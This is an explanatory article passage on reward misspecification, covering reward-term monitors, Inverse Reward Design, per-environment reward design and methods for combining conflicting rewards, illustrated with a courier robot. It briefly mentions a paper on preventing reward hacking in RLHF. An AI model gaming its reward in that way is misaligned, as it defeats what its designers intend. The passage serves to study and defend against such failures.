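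The code that computes the reward terms is the easiest thing to keep after training. In the training building, the robot always delivers within 8 minutes and its P score is always 0, so a monitor could raise an alarm if P falls below 0 or if no parcel has arrived after 10 minutes. It would detect the failure to deliver in the second building and the close pass in the third, though it would detect the close pass only after the robot had passed somebody.

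To act earlier, the monitor needs predictions. Separate value estimates for each term, as in Q-decomposition, provide them, but estimates learned in one building may be wrong in another. With a map and the positions of the people, a program could calculate the time and number of close passes for each route. It could then choose a route by the properties "deliver the parcel" and "pass nobody closely" instead of by the total reward, and it would pick the detour in all three buildings. The robot also needs a policy that can follow whichever route the program chooses. If the robot has learned only to go where T + P is highest, the program can't send it elsewhere, even after the conflict is detected.

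Language models make this easier because a model can write several answers before the user sees any. A program can score each answer on every reward term separately and reject those that break a property. This helps only if at least one answer is acceptable and the program still works on the new kind of question.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

The monitor and the route planner both rely on the designer's terms or properties being right in the new environment. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. Like He and Dragan's later method, it treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the training environment. It then makes the robot cautious in other environments instead of asking for a revised reward.

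Inverse Reward Design gives the example of Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training map contains only dirt, grass and the target, so she leaves lava out of the reward. If the robot later finds lava on the shortest route and takes the reward literally, it drives into the lava. But any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the training map, so Alice's reward is no evidence that lava is harmless.

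The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training. If w stands for the true weights, w̃ for the written ones and M for the training environment, then

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β × w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ lists how much of each feature, such as steps on grass, the robot accumulates on average when it follows the written reward in M. The product w·φ̃ is therefore the true value of that behaviour. The number β sets how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward:

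P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees the written reward. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so a candidate doesn't become more probable just by giving every behaviour a high value.

For the courier robot, suppose the right penalty for passing a person is 1, 3 or 6, each equally likely at first, and β is 1. The designer wrote 3 and saw the robot take the detour in the training building. The formula gives:

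| Possible true penalty | Probability after inference | Value of the direct route in the third building |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 4 |
| 3 | 41% | 2 |
| 6 | 42% | −1 |

Although the designer wrote a penalty of 3, a penalty of 6 is about as likely, because both lead to the detour in training. A penalty of 1 is less likely, because it would have made the direct route better there.

The robot's choice depends on how it plans as well as on the probabilities. On average, the direct route in the third building is worth about 1.1, more than staying put (0) or taking the detour (−2), so a robot that maximises average reward walks past the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case among sampled rewards. The direct route could be worth −1, so the robot stays put.

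The researchers tested the method on small grid maps that were 5% lava and counted how often the robot entered the lava. Robots using the inference did so less often than robots that took the reward literally. The inference also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings. The written reward relied on only one of the sensors, but a reward that relied on the other would have worked just as well in training. The robot using the inference went to a target that both sensors recognised. The two sensors resemble two reward terms that rise together in training and diverge later.

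In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. The method worked nearly as well when the reward used these numbers directly. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target and the reward used those labels. The method then had to infer a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that explained behaviour planned on the labelled map, and estimate how uncertain that sum was.

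A less obvious weakness of planning for the worst case is that the result depends on which outcome counts as zero. In the courier example, staying put is worth 0 under every candidate. Suppose the program instead measures each option against the direct route. The direct route is then always worth 0, and if the true penalty is 1, staying put is worth −4 and the detour −6. The robot now walks past the person, even though the probabilities and the rule have not changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results by measuring against typical behaviour in training, but they expected the right reference point to vary with the situation.

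The method also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good. A robot that has never seen a pot of gold will treat it much like lava. The inference also can't find the true reward if it isn't among the candidates. For example, varying the penalty in P never repairs T. The original experiments used only weighted sums of features, though *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only that the inference can be approximated.

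A search of papers from 2025 onwards found no test of inverse reward design on recent models. The closest paper found, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), also allows for errors in the reward, but only during training. A reward model is a network that predicts people's preferences, and its errors can cause training to reinforce an answer it should discourage. The method reweights answers according to how robust the decision to reinforce or discourage them is to such errors. In the paper's illustration, this prevented reward hacking and raised the true reward. The method doesn't give the trained policy a way to respond to doubt about the reward in a new environment.

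### One reward for each environment

A designer can provide better evidence by writing more than one reward. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, ask for a separate reward in each training environment. A program then infers a common reward by multiplying the evidence from all of them:

P(w | all written rewards) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ)

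Suppose the courier designer has already changed T to 20 minus the minutes, so that slow deliveries are worthwhile. The detour then scores best only if the penalty exceeds 1.5 in the training building, 3.5 in the second and 7 in the third. Tuning each building separately, the designer might choose 2, 4 and 8. If the designer used their average, about 4.7, the robot would go past the person in the third building. The inference gives more weight to penalties above 7, because only those make the detour best in all three.

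Ratner and colleagues compared designing a separate reward for each environment with the usual process, in which a person adjusts one reward until it works everywhere. Thirty people designed rewards for grid maps, and sixty designed them for a simulated robot arm that had to keep away from a person and a vase. On average across the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time, and the resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also found separate design easier. In the grid study, their average rating for ease and speed was 5.49, compared with 2.35 for the usual process.

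Some of the improvement could have come from the inference alone, so the researchers also applied it to the rewards people designed for all the environments together. Designing a reward separately for each environment still gave lower regret.

In further tests on grid maps, separate design had smaller benefits, taking 25.7% less time and producing 43.6% less regret on average. It helped most when each map contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With all five, people had to balance everything at once anyway, and with only two, the balance was easy to find with either method. Separate design saved a significant amount of time when there were five maps, but not when there were three, seven or nine.

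The participants had an easier job than a real designer, who also has to decide what the robot should do. The researchers showed them the path the robot should take and asked for a reward that would produce it. The robot in these tests followed the average of the inferred rewards, so the method improved the reward without making the robot any more cautious in an environment unlike all the others.

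### When two rewards disagree

Inference from several rewards works if they are all reasonable guides to one underlying goal. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, consider what to do when at least one is wrong. For example, Alice says she wants avocado toast, but her past choices suggest that she prefers cake. Multiplying the two pieces of evidence can give a meaningless answer, because every possible reward makes one of them very unlikely. The researchers would rather have the program become less certain and keep a broader range of rewards in play. They propose four criteria for that range:

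- **Mixed weights.** It includes rewards that take some weights from one source and some from the other, in case each source is wrong about different things.
- **Intermediate trade-offs.** If one reward favours a $9 flight lasting an hour and the other a $1 flight lasting nine, the range includes rewards that favour $2 for five hours or $6 for two.
- **Agreement.** If both rewards lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the range do too.
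- **Balance.** Behaviour from each source is about equally likely, even if one reward uses larger numbers.

A plain sum gives a single reward instead of a range, and it can even lose something on which both sources agree. Suppose one reward pays the courier robot for speed and the other for quietness:

| Route | Speed reward | Quietness reward | Sum | Parcel stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 10 | 0 | 10 | yes |
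| Back corridor | 0 | 10 | 10 | yes |
| Courtyard | 8 | 8 | 16 | no |

The robot stays indoors when it optimizes each reward alone, but goes through the rain when it optimizes their sum. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove the general point with an abstract example of the same form.

Their own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviour instead of numbers. It generates some runs with a policy for the first reward and the rest with a policy for the second, then infers a reward that would explain the whole set. Repeating this with different proportions produces the range. A variant, MIRD-IF, also generates runs from rewards with mixed weights. The methods compare as follows:

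| Method | Mixed weights | Intermediate trade-offs | Agreement | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | no | no | only if the two rewards lead to the same behaviour in every respect | no |
| MIRD | no | no | even if they agree on only part of the behaviour | yes |
| MIRD-IF | yes | yes | only if every mixture of their weights also agrees | yes |

No method fully meets all four criteria, because the first and third conflict. In a simulated kitchen, one reward strongly favoured cake and the other toast, while both slightly favoured pasta. Cake and toast need dough, and making dough uses up the flour needed for pasta. The robot avoided actions that would make any plausible reward harder to satisfy later. With the sum of the two rewards, it made cake or toast. With MIRD, it made dough, which kept both options open but ruled out pasta. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone, which kept pasta possible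 in case both sources were wrong about their favourite.

To test how well each method balanced the two rewards, the researchers fixed the reward for toast at 1 and varied the reward for cake from 0.01 to 0.7. When they summed the rewards, the robot always made toast. It was least likely to make toast under MIRD and MIRD-IF, but it sometimes did nothing when it could safely have made dough.

MIRD guarantees only that, under the true reward, following any reward in its range is never worse than following the worse of the two original rewards. This doesn't help if both are bad. The tests used one tiny kitchen environment, and the program was given all of its rules. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that generating even one reward for the range could take too much computation in a realistic environment.

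### Stopping, asking or acting cautiously

A robot that detects a conflict needs something to do until the conflict is resolved. Stopping is safe only if the situation won't get worse while the robot waits. It is attractive because it needs no further calculation, and for a courier robot it usually only delays a parcel. But a car that brakes may be hit from behind, and a donor organ may spoil if the drone carrying it lands early. Even the courier robot could block a fire exit if it stops in a corridor.

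Asking is better when somebody can answer in time and the answer will be useful again. In the inverse reward design example, learning the true penalty before choosing a route would raise the robot's expected score in the third building from about 1.1 to 1.5. The gain is small for one trip, but the answer applies to every later trip. A drone with half a second between commands can't wait for a reply. Frequent questions are also a burden, especially if many are unnecessary. He and Dragan avoid the time pressure by asking the designer about difficult environments before deployment, but their method can't cover an environment that their program never proposes.

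Cautious action suits a robot that must keep working without help. It does harm when every useful action is unfamiliar, because the robot then avoids valuable things as well as dangerous ones. It can also give a false sense of safety, because a program that uses the direct route as its reference point will classify walking past somebody as the cautious choice.

These defaults can work together if the robot postpones only the steps it can't undo. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a robot to begin an ambitious plan, then pause for more information when the next action would rule out something its owner might want. The courier robot could set off before it gets an answer to its question, as long as the direct route and the detour start along the same corridor. If it still has no answer when it reaches the point where the routes split, it could wait there if it is carrying an ordinary parcel.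 If it is carrying urgent medicine, the designer would need to decide in advance whether a close pass is better than a late delivery.
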